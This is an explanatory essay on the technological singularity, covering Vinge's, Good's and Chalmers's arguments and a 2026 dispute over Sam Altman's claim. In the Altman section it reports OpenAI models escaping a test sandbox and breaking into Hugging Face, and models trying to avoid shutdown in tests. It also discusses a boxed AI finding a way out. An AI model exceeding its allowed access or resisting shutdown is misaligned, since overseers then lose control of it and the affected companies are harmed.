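# Superhuman intelligence and the singularity: which comes first, and whether people would recognise it in advance

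## What "singularity" and "superhuman intelligence" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes human affairs so deeply that people's existing ways of understanding them stop working. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its best-known form. In his account, the invention of a mind more intelligent than any human's causes the change.

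The first question is whether superhuman intelligence has to exist before a singularity can happen, or whether very fast technical progress could bring one about by itself. The second is whether people could recognise a singularity beforehand or as it happened. Answering the first would not settle the second, because events can happen in a strict order without the people living through them noticing anything unusual.

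Both answers depend on what the words mean, and the words have moved about a good deal.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The term "singularity" entered this subject through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a fellow mathematician who had helped to found the theory of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it made in how people live. The trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam describes this in a single sentence, which does not mention thinking machines. He does not use quotation marks, so the phrase may as easily be his own as von Neumann's.

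That idea had a separate history. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones, and Good called the resulting chain an intelligence explosion.

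Vinge connected the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. He first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said it had struck him that once a human-equivalent intelligence existed, the creative impetus would soon stop coming from people, and the result would be "in some sense unknowable". In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling" at the subject in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. There he compared the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He also complained, as a novelist, that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back far enough for the world to stay intelligible.

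Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the text that later writers usually cite, at a NASA symposium ten years afterwards. He quoted both Ulam and Good, but thought that von Neumann, in the remarks Ulam reported, still had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity".

### Why superhumanity, and what progress would be without it

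Vinge argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does, because they can run a "what if" in their heads, while natural selection has to try each design in the world. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would, he reasoned, open a second gap of the same kind. He later considered several comparisons for the singularity, including fire, agriculture and the printing press, and thought the closest was perhaps the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom.

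Vinge wrote that without superhuman intelligence, we would be left with "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He was thinking of Gunther Stent's *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), which forecast an end of progress. In Vinge's version, computer hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work that further improvement needs. Signal processing becomes superb, but nothing ever "wakes up". People would probably see the period as a golden age. Vinge noted that Stent had granted that a transhuman intelligence would be enough to make his forecast wrong.

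Vinge's later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), clarifies the phrase "never properly absorbed". It describes an "Age of Failed Dreams" with extraordinarily good entertainment and huge databases that no software can properly exploit. Vinge cited "Edelson's Law", a wry rule that the number of important insights people fail to have grows exponentially with time. On this view, technology produces material faster than people can work through it, so without superhuman intelligence, human understanding limits progress, and more gadgets do not raise that limit.

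He also suggested, half-jokingly, that the glut might come about because the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. This formula is in the comments, some of them dated 2003, that accompany the reprinted essay, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*. If hardware doubles in power every two years, it is 2^(*t*/2) times as powerful after *t* years, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to *t*. The maximum effectiveness of software would then grow only linearly while hardware improved exponentially. Vinge thought this kind of failure, in which people have the raw computing power but cannot organise it into a mind, was the strongest argument against a singularity ever happening.

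He was less consistent about the "essence" of the singularity than the slogan implies. The 1993 essay first calls superhumanity the essence, then a few pages later says it is "the intellectual runaway". Superhumanity could occur without a runaway, because a superhuman mind might find it too hard to build a smarter one. The singularity therefore arrives with the first superhuman mind if superhumanity is the essence, but later or not at all if the runaway is.

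### What the two analogies imply

Vinge (2005), in slides for the Accelerating Change conference, gave two reasons for choosing the word "singularity". One comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost. A familiar example is 1/*x*, which goes to infinity at zero. But the absolute value of *x* also has a singular point at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to +1 while its value stays finite. Vinge said outright that nothing need become infinite, so the common objection that no real quantity can grow without limit does not apply to his use of the word.

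An exponential curve, the usual picture of technological progress, has no singularity in the mathematical sense. It grows by the same factor over every equal stretch of time, so no point on it is special. To reach infinity at a definite date *T*, growth has to be faster than exponential, such as 1/(*T* − *t*). Vinge's reference list includes a 2001 paper by Johansen and Sornette on a finite-time singularity of that sort in world population and economic figures, but he described it as coming from "a very different direction".

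Vinge's physical analogy for the singularity is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable". The black hole of the *Omni* piece fits this only loosely. An outsider lacks information about a black hole because no signal gets out, whereas Vinge's point was about comprehension. In his 2012 talk *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, he held that the world after the singularity would be unintelligible even if a friend could somehow go ahead and report back (Vinge, 2012). Five years earlier, he had called it as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm".

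In the same talk, Vinge retold the roboticist Hans Moravec's answer to this. Moravec argued that a person who enhanced their own intelligence in step with the hardware would pass human level smoothly and understand events throughout, and he said he intended "to ride that curve". Vinge kept his claim, but the exchange shows that it applies to unaided humans. The same transition could be gradual for people who enhanced themselves.

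Neither analogy settles the two questions. You can't tell from a corner in a graph what caused it. A place where the rules change could be obvious to everyone who reaches it, even if they can't understand what comes next.

### Three senses of the word

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for several different theses. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished them in *Three Major Singularity Schools* and identified a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

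The accelerating-change school starts from the observation that technology helps people develop more technology, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, but people intuitively expect the future to move at the pace of the past. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, that can be used to predict the dates of future developments. Its chief advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) contrasts an "intuitive linear view" with a "historical exponential view" and has a section on setting a date for the singularity, which Kurzweil puts at 2045.

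Yudkowsky called Vinge's school of thought on the singularity the event horizon. It holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on them, the future will become different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, just as you couldn't know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move unless you played at its level.

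Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence-explosion school, which holds that smarter minds build still smarter ones. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky observed that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law, the long regular growth in computing hardware, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 is predicting what the second school considers unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will be much slower than the third school expects.

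The sorting is useful, though Vinge doesn't quite fit his category. He wrote of an "exponential runaway" and thought Good had captured its essence. He also did not always hold the strong claim about prediction. In *Wired* in 1995, in a passage that Elon University reproduces, he said that things beyond the singularity are "completely unknowable", but in his 2005 slides he wrote only "less knowable". In the *Wired* passage he also called his own vision "very narrow". It was that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is a small leap to machines that are smarter, and that ends the human era.

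Which comes first depends on the role each school gives superhuman intelligence. In Vinge's sense and in Good's, it starts the process. In the accelerating-change sense, it is a milestone on a curve that has been rising for centuries, and the term "singularity" could apply without it.

Public use of the word in 2026 shifts between all of these meanings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a claim that Riemer and Peter (2026) quote and dispute in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. In December he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. The two statements conflict unless the word changed its meaning or the singularity has no definite boundary. Between Altman's two statements, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, judged in *In which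 I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* that the world was in the "early stages". The payments company Stripe used the word for a change in an economic trend, which doesn't require superhuman intelligence. It dated the start to 1 January 2026 because the number of new firms jumped, though it admitted that the term was "fuzzy", TechSpot reported.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

"Superhuman" needs as much care, because its definitions vary in strictness. The 1993 essay refers to entities with "greater-than-human intelligence" without elaborating. The 2007 talk sets a much stricter standard, describing creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", whether people create them or become them. A system that outdid every mathematician alive but fell short of an ordinary novelist would meet a loose reading of the first definition and clearly fail the second. Good's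 1965 definition, which covers "all the intellectual activities", is also fairly strict.

Vinge also distinguished two ways of being more than human, while arguing against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine a superhuman machine and use its results safely. Vinge compared the machine to a person locked in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely find a way out. He called this kind of mind, human in quality but very fast, weakly superhuman.

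At a million-fold speed-up, a subjective year passes in about 32 seconds, since a year contains about 31.6 million seconds. A master who spends one minute reading a message gives the prisoner nearly two years to plan the next. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of thought.

Strong superhumanity is a difference in the quality of the mind, though Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like. He argued for it by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach even one human insight in a thousand years of dog life. At the million-fold rate, those years would take just under nine hours, but the mind would still be a dog's. Speed gives a mind more of the thoughts it can already have, but extra time does not bring it closer to any thoughts that are entirely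 out of its reach.

Vinge qualified this in an aside in the NASA text, remarking that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it fast, "we might see something different". The aside is missing from *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version that *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter. The aside matters because a fast human-level mind, unlike a fast dog, might work out how to rewire itself, so weak superhumanity could lead to the strong kind. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence stopped at the weak model, and that better guesses would come from thinking about minds able to copy and merge parts of themselves.

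### Five paths

Nothing in these definitions says that the superhuman mind must be a computer program. In an interview with Richard Marshall for the magazine *3:AM*, Vinge listed five paths to it:

- Artificial intelligence. People create a superhuman mind in computers.
- Intelligence amplification. Interfaces join people to computers so closely that the person becomes superhuman. In the 2012 talk Vinge looked forward to an interface that returns answers about as fast as a person remembers things.
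- Biomedical enhancement. People improve the workings of their own brains.
- The internet. Humanity and its networked computers together become a superhuman being. As early signs Vinge cited amateurs who predicted how proteins fold better than trained molecular biologists, and crowds of volunteers who got through a year's expected data analysis in about 100 hours.
- Digital Gaia. The microprocessors embedded in ordinary objects form a network that becomes a superhuman being. This one scared him most, since he expected such a world to be about as stable as the financial markets.

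The first four were already in the 1993 essay. The fifth appeared there only in passing.

Three of the five have people inside the superhuman system, which makes the threshold hard to place. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. If test scores were the standard, people would have crossed the threshold more than thirty years ago. In 2005 he went further and called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". Yet he plainly did not think on either occasion that the singularity had happened. He was looking for a new category of being, and he conceded to Marshall that people could dispute how intimate the link between human and machine must be to create one.

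## Whether superhuman intelligence comes before, with or after the singularity

Vinge held that no singularity can happen without superhuman intelligence. People sometimes reverse this and say that there is no superhuman intelligence before a singularity. That is a different claim, because it rules out any period when superhuman minds exist but the singularity has not yet happened. You can accept either claim and reject the other, depending on what you take the singularity to be.

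| If the singularity is ... | Order of events | Superhuman minds beforehand? | Possible without them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the arrival of superhuman intelligence | Both at once | No, by definition | No, by definition |
| the upheaval which that arrival causes | Superhuman intelligence, then the singularity | Yes, for hours or for decades | No |
| runaway progress, whatever starts it | The singularity, then perhaps superhuman intelligence | Not necessarily | Yes |

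### Arrival and upheaval

Vinge sometimes identified the singularity with the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In his 2005 slides, he supposed that computing would keep improving exponentially for a few more decades and said the "killer app" would be "the development of creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans". He then asked why anyone should call this development, which he referred to as "this transition", the technological singularity.

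On this usage, no superhuman intelligence exists before a singularity by definition, just as nobody is a parent before their first child. The statement doesn't tell us when a singularity would happen or what would follow. Suppose someone built a machine that surpassed people at everything, unplugged it after an hour and told nobody. The singularity would already have happened, which most people, and probably Vinge, would have found an odd thing to say.

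Vinge often wrote as if the singularity came after superhuman intelligence. He opened the 1993 essay by forecasting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." "Shortly after" implies two events. The same essay calls the creation of such minds the cause of a change comparable to the rise of human life, which also treats the creation and the change as distinct. His 2005 slides faintly suggest the same order. In them he hoped that intelligence amplification would let researchers keep up "as events slide closer and closer to the edge of the runaway". Those researchers are already amplified before the runaway begins. If any of them counts as superhuman, then superhuman intelligence comes first, by however long they can delay the runaway.

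The length of the gap is uncertain, and it could conceivably last decades. Vinge's figures for the transition run from under 100 hours to years, but his favourite analogy, the rise of humans among the animals, would allow far longer. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and took up farming only in the last 12,000 or so. For most of that time, humans would have looked to an observer like a clever and fairly uncommon species of ape. Vinge expected machines to go much faster because they could try out ideas in simulation. Still, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person has to wait for a chip factory to be built or a cell culture to grow, and it needs money and other people's cooperation to start either.

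Taken this way, Vinge's theory can turn out to be false. Superhuman intelligence has to come before the upheaval, but the upheaval might never follow, because the superhuman minds are few, expensive or interested in something else.

### Runaway progress without a superhuman mind

Vinge did not think rapid progress was enough for a singularity. In the 2005 slides, progress too complex and rapid to comprehend appears only as a comparison for the singularity. Other writers start from rapid progress and treat superhuman intelligence as its result.

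Harris's summary of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes an AI system that might improve itself, become better at improving itself, and repeat this many times. It might be much smarter than the average person only at the end of the process. This description doesn't require the system to start at human level. When Yudkowsky wrote about the singularity in the late 1990s, he thought the program that started it might be far less than human.

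The computer scientist Donald Knuth made a related observation in 2023, which Willison (2023) quotes. Novelists had written for decades about life after superintelligent machines. But as far as Knuth knew, none had realised that a world of barely intelligent machines, "0.01% intelligent (say)", would almost surely come first, with millions of people using them at almost no cost. That world has since arrived, with machines well above the 0.01% level. The disputed question is whether runaway progress can start there.

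The economist Robin Hanson has made the best-known case that machine minds no cleverer than people could transform the economy if they were cheap to copy. His argument uses a standard model of growth, in which output depends on capital (*K*), such as buildings, machines and computers, and on labour (*L*). In a simple version, output is proportional to *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7, where the exponents are roughly the usual shares of income going to capital and labour. If capital doubles and the number of workers stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 23 per cent. The next doubling costs twice as much and raises output by only another 23 per cent. Investment alone therefore brings diminishing returns, because workers are scarce and take about twenty years to raise and train.

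If factories could also produce workers, labour would grow along with capital, and doubling both would double output. The main remaining limit would be how fast the economy could build more of its own equipment, including artificial minds. In a 2001 model, Hanson found that this could raise growth rates by a factor of ten or more. He also estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the age of foraging and every 900 years in the age of farming, and has doubled about every 15 years since industry took over. Growth thus sped up roughly 280-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

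The new workers in this scenario are only as clever as the people they replace, but there are a great many of them.

Strictly speaking, though, Hanson's argument does not lead to runaway progress. In an economy that keeps doubling every month, each doubling takes as long as the last. The economy has only moved from one exponential curve to a steeper one. On a logarithmic graph, this change appears as two straight lines meeting at a corner, the kind of singular point that the absolute value of *x* has at zero. Hanson's economy would therefore fit Vinge's mathematical analogy rather well, without containing any individual mind that Vinge would have called superhuman.

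AI that helps with AI research comes closer to a true runaway. Building a better model takes programming, mathematics, good judgment about experiments and patience, but not the ability to write a good novel or calm a frightened child. A system could therefore do most of the work on its successor while falling well short of people overall, and even further short of Vinge's strict 2007 definition. If the successor arrives sooner and does more of the work on the next system, runaway progress has begun before anything superhuman exists.

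Suppose AI does nine tenths of the research instantly, and people do the remaining tenth at their old pace. Research then goes ten times as fast and stays at that speed. For research to speed up further, the human share has to keep shrinking, and for a lasting runaway it has to approach zero. By then the AI can do everything a human researcher does, and much faster, which makes it weakly superhuman, at least as a researcher. Vinge's ordering therefore still holds in a narrower form, because a runaway might start with minds below human level but probably couldn't get far with them alone.

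The order also depends on how strictly superhuman intelligence is defined. A stricter definition is met later, so more upheaval can happen first. Someone who accepts any system with greater-than-human ability in research will tend to find that superhuman intelligence came before the runaway, while someone who also requires it to be better than people at writing novels and comforting frightened children may look at the same history and find that it came afterwards.

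### Things that are already superhuman

In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and ordinary life continued. Chess programs are now far stronger than any human player. A big aircraft maker can design an airliner that no single engineer fully understands, and the scientific community knows more than any one scientist. If these count as superhuman intelligence, then either it came long before any singularity, or the singularity happened some time ago and hardly anyone remarked on it.

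Vinge's own example from 2005, humanity as a whole, is the most awkward, but the context explains how he could give it without noticing a problem. His friend Mike Gannis feared intelligence amplification because people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, whereas machines designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Vinge thought this was a fair worry and recommended encouraging public research and spreading its benefits widely, since technology could draw on humanity's combined wisdom a little at a time. He meant this as a safeguard, and he gave no rule for distinguishing this collective wisdom from the superhuman intellect he had forecast earlier in the same talk.

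Adding generality to the definition would exclude Deep Blue, which could only play chess, but the definition would still include science, which deals with every subject, and humanity.

Vinge's distinction between speed and quality might help with those cases. A thousand dogs are no more likely than one fast dog to arrive at a human insight. Similarly, a firm of ten thousand people arguably has more thoughts and better records than one person, but no thought that wouldn't fit into some employee's head. This seems right for most firms, but the argument is harder to apply to science. About a hundred mathematicians produced the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. A person can understand each step, but probably nobody has ever held the whole proof in mind. The definition doesn't settle whether the whole is a superhuman thought or a long series of human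 ones.

One could instead require the ability to design better minds, which Good's chain depends on. Chess programs and aircraft makers fail this test, but AI companies pass it because designing better minds is their business. Humanity also passes, since it has produced every AI system so far. If that is enough, the intelligence explosion began around the time of the first computers and has been fairly slow so far.

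Requiring the system to design better minds without human involvement would exclude humanity, but it would also exclude every mixture of people and machines. That would rule out three of Vinge's five paths, including amplification, the one he most wanted to encourage.

Changing the standard of comparison is neater. If superhuman means better than humanity as a whole, not just better than any one person, then humanity can't qualify, because nothing surpasses itself. But that threshold is extremely high, and a great deal of runaway progress could happen below it. The threshold may also rise as people improve. Vinge wrote of surpassing "present-day humans", which fixes the standard at a particular date. Sanders reports that Altman, who in December 2026 proposed a limit on how far AI may outstrip people, didn't think the limit had to be permanent, "because I think people will get smarter". If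 the standard rises with human ability, a machine could improve for years and never become superhuman.

A stricter definition would count a mind as superhuman only if it sets off a runaway. That would eliminate all the false alarms, but it would also make Vinge's claim true by definition again, and the claim would no longer be a theory.

The simplest way to repair the definition is probably to require general ability and enough skill at designing minds that unaided human thought no longer sets the pace of progress. This excludes Deep Blue, the aircraft maker and science as people practised it in 2005, but includes an amplified researcher. It is also close to the idea that Vinge said first struck him, that the creative impetus would stop coming from people. Who is setting the pace remains an empirical question under this definition.

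### Altman's singularity

Altman said on 25 July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", but he did not say which singularity he meant. In Revista Mercado's *Un especialista cuestionó la idea de que la IA ya esté en* (2026), Franco Scapin, co-founder of a company called Rocbird, pointed out that the remark was one answer in an hour-long interview on the podcast *Relentless*, during a conversation about Altman's personal reasons for continuing to lead OpenAI. Altman was more or less reminiscing, not making an announcement or presenting a result. He said that he and his colleagues had discussed such things over lunch a decade earlier "in a very not-serious way", and that they were now in that moment. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, he added that for the first time in more than a decade he had been wondering "what is the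 next thing".

The timing gave the remark more weight. Days before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed environment during a security test, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were searching for material that would help them complete the test.

Reporters had to interpret Altman's offhand sentence for themselves, and they read it both as a claim about runaway progress and as a claim about superhuman ability. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took Altman to be saying that AI could now improve itself. Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era*, also took the claim to be about a feedback loop, in which AI tools write software and do research that improves later AI, and added that this did not necessarily make today's systems smarter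 than people at every task. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* instead explained the singularity as the moment when AI becomes better than people at generating results.

Altman's earlier writing suggests that the runaway comes first. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", which implies that superintelligence had not yet arrived. He did say that existing systems were "smarter than people in many ways". He also said that ChatGPT was in some big sense more powerful than any human who has ever lived, but he seems to have been thinking of the hundreds of millions of people who relied on it. Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* reports that he also predicted that year that AI would surpass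 human intelligence across the board by 2030.

He said that a set of self-reinforcing loops had begun. In the first, AI speeds up research. Scientists were already telling him that AI made them two or three times as productive, and AI researchers could use it to find better algorithms or new computing hardware. If they could do ten years' research in one year, or in a month, the pace of progress would change. He granted that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In the second loop, the value that AI creates pays for the data centres that run more of it. In the third, people build the first million humanoid robots by conventional means, and the robots then mine the ore, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots and chips, so that human labour no longer limits production. This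 third loop is Hanson's mechanism carried out by robots, and it does not need a superhuman mind at any stage.

Fortune (2025) defined "takeoff" as the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and placed Altman among those who expect a slow, or at least "slowish", one. His essay supports this description, since he expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit", with each wonder becoming routine and then something that people take for granted. He wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is one smooth curve.

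That is a good description of an exponential. A quantity that doubles every year will be about a thousand times larger in ten years and was about a thousand times smaller ten years ago. But the description doesn't fit well with the essay's opening words, "We are past the event horizon", because an event horizon has a definite location and no point on a smooth exponential is special. Altman could say that the process was under way, but his description gave him no way to tell when it had started, and so no basis for saying that it had started by 2025 and not by 1995.

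In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied at length to Altman's essay, objecting to the word "gentle". He thought Altman was trying to persuade people that everything would turn out fine when by default it would not. The two may not have disagreed much about the order of events.

In December 2026, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", which seems like a retreat from his July statement. In the same interview, Sanders reports, he described "full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement without human input, as a button nobody had pushed yet, and said he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if somebody did. He also spoke of models becoming "much smarter than people" as something still to come. He may have used "singularity" to mean the loops in July and either the fully automatic version or the superhuman models in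 December, which would make his statements consistent. This is a guess, and he may just talk loosely on podcasts.

### Who agreed, and by what test

Elon Musk agreed, writing "We are in the Singularity" on X in response to a post about recent AI advances. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports no criterion for this claim.

Yaniv Romano, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Technion in Haifa, told The Jerusalem Post that Altman meant AI had become better than people at solving problems, and that there was good evidence for this. His example was a mathematical problem that ChatGPT had solved and that a person without special training could not have. This is weak evidence of superhuman ability, since professional mathematicians routinely solve such problems too. Problem-solving is also only one kind of ability. Romano acknowledged that his test was difficult to apply, because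 a model can produce thousands of results that would take the best mathematicians years to reach and even longer to check.

Two professors, Riemer and Peter, disputed Altman's claim in an article that also appeared as the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They argued that current AI fails two tests taken from Vinge: a system must improve itself repeatedly, and machine intelligence must exceed human intelligence.

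On self-improvement, they pointed out that developers fix a language model's parameters before anyone uses it. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. To make it smarter, people would have to start another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of energy. They accepted that models help by generating training data and writing code, but only within a process that people had started.

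The point about the parameters is accurate but matters less than they suppose. In Good's chain, machines design better machines, so the designer can stay as it is, as a human engineer more or less does, as long as its successor is better. The point about people starting the process is stronger, but that arrangement can change, and OpenAI's agents have since been finishing a growing share of the company's research tasks unaided.

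Their argument about exceeding human intelligence is odder. They held that "there is no single ladder" for people and machines to climb, so asking which is more intelligent "does not compute". AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is very bad at others that any child can do. But if the comparison makes no sense, no machine could ever pass their test, and the fact that none had passed it in July 2026 is not evidence about AI at that time. Vinge's 2007 definition avoids this problem, because a creature that surpasses people in every intellectual and creative dimension is above them on every ladder, however many there are. Current systems fail to meet that definition for a factual reason, which is that they are worse than people at some tasks.

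Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at Cambridge, told Al Jazeera that the singularity is the point at which AI is so capable, and advancing so fast, that it transforms civilisation in ways people can't control or predict. He thought the most likely route was AI that rapidly designs its own successors, and said "We aren't there yet." He preferred to say that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", a phrase Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had used in May. Ó hÉigeartaigh said AI was driving breakthroughs in mathematics and taking over programming, and that new large-scale threats were appearing in cybersecurity.

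Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, as setting different conditions. People would have to lose control of an AI, and the AI would have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The Hugging Face attack met the first condition for a while at most. The models were still working on a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. These conditions have little to do with intelligence, since a computer worm sustains itself and a superhuman machine might do exactly what its owners told it to do.

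The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, doubted that there would ever be "a single magic moment" that later generations would call the singularity, because intelligence has many dimensions and progress on them is uneven. In his view, if there was one, it would not come this decade. He too thought "foothills" was safer. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports his other reasons: the executives had not defined their term, people could still switch the systems off, employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring again, and the promised age of abundance had not come. The last is a strange test of Vinge's idea, because Vinge expected a golden age with a glut of technical riches if the singularity did not happen.

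According to The Week, the philosopher Nick Bostrom saw "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current AI, but no ability to go on learning. He compared working with it to having a brilliant and very well-educated recruit who is always on their first day in the job.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Most of the disagreement about whether the singularity had begun by July 2026 was over the word itself. Scapin observed that the term has no single agreed definition, and that Altman's "gentle singularity" leaves even more room for interpretation. The two sides largely agreed about the state of the technology. AI was helping to build AI, but not on its own, and it was far better than people at some things and worse at others. Altman had conceded this unevenness in his essay a year before Riemer and Peter used it to argue against him, and they in turn called the systems "remarkable".

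People who agree on a definition of the singularity can still disagree about the facts. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) reported on two South African experts who agreed on the test but reached different verdicts. People can disagree, for example, about how much AI research still needs a person, and whether that share is falling towards zero or levelling off. Altman's forecast that AI will surpass people in every area by 2030 and Marcus's denial that any singularity will come this decade can't easily both be right, whatever the result is called.

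Marcus thought people could control AI. He said they could "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that greed was the main reason they didn't. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Al Jazeera that the attack on Hugging Face had gone on for several days before OpenAI's team realised the model had reached the open internet. He also said that the most advanced models often try to avoid shutdown in tests. He thought they probably couldn't get round a kill switch yet, but that a more capable model would have had plenty of time to find a way during the attack.

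## How superhuman intelligence would set off runaway progress

If superhuman intelligence comes first, some mechanism has to lead from it to runaway progress. Vinge took most of his mechanism from Good, whose argument is a few sentences long and is missing a step or two.

### Good's argument

Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge quotes this condition, which other writers sometimes omit.

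A machine that is better than people at designing machines can improve on their designs, but it isn't obvious that it can design one more intelligent than itself. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that it can. People built the first such machine, so it is at most as intelligent as the best machine people can design. Because it designs better than they do, it can produce something more intelligent than their best, and therefore more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same.

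One weak point in Good's argument is that he compared the machine with one person, but thousands of people work on a leading AI model or a new chip. A machine that outdid each of them separately might still be a worse designer than all of them together. A company could address this by running thousands of copies of the machine, as long as it had enough chips.

The other weak point is the size of the steps, since endless improvement doesn't produce an explosion if the steps shrink fast enough. If the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, on some scale, and each later machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence doubles in a little over seven generations and rises a thousandfold in about 73. If each improvement is instead half as large as the last (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), every machine still designs a better one, but none is ever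 more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original designers.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument in three stages. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
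2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the latter. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters".

He supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that the emulation would be an AI. Developers have since made a lot of progress in AI without emulating a brain, so the argument now matters mainly as a fallback.

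The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, meaning one that people can improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the method to produce a superhuman child. Brain emulation may have the same defect, since copying a brain more accurately wouldn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks much more promising, because developers can enlarge the network, train it for longer, give it more data or find a better algorithm, and they have done all of these through many generations of systems. The premise is fairly strong for current AI, although an extension may be possible but too expensive.

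Good gave no argument for the third premise. Chalmers supported it with the proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This rules out the shrinking series of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent. But the thesis is an assumption about how hard the design problem becomes, and Chalmers recognised that diminishing returns could make it false.

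Chalmers also saw that intelligence might not be a single quantity, an objection Riemer and Peter later pressed against Altman. He answered that the argument needs only one ability that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with more still. Skill at AI research is an obvious candidate. The explosion can then go ahead without any general scale of intelligence, but the conclusion is narrower and falls short of Vinge's 2007 definition. Machines would far surpass people at AI research and at whatever else improves along with it, which may or may not include writing novels.

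A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers listed disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war could destroy the factories, or people could ban the research. The machines might also decline to build smarter successors, perhaps because they could not trust them any more than people could trust the machines.

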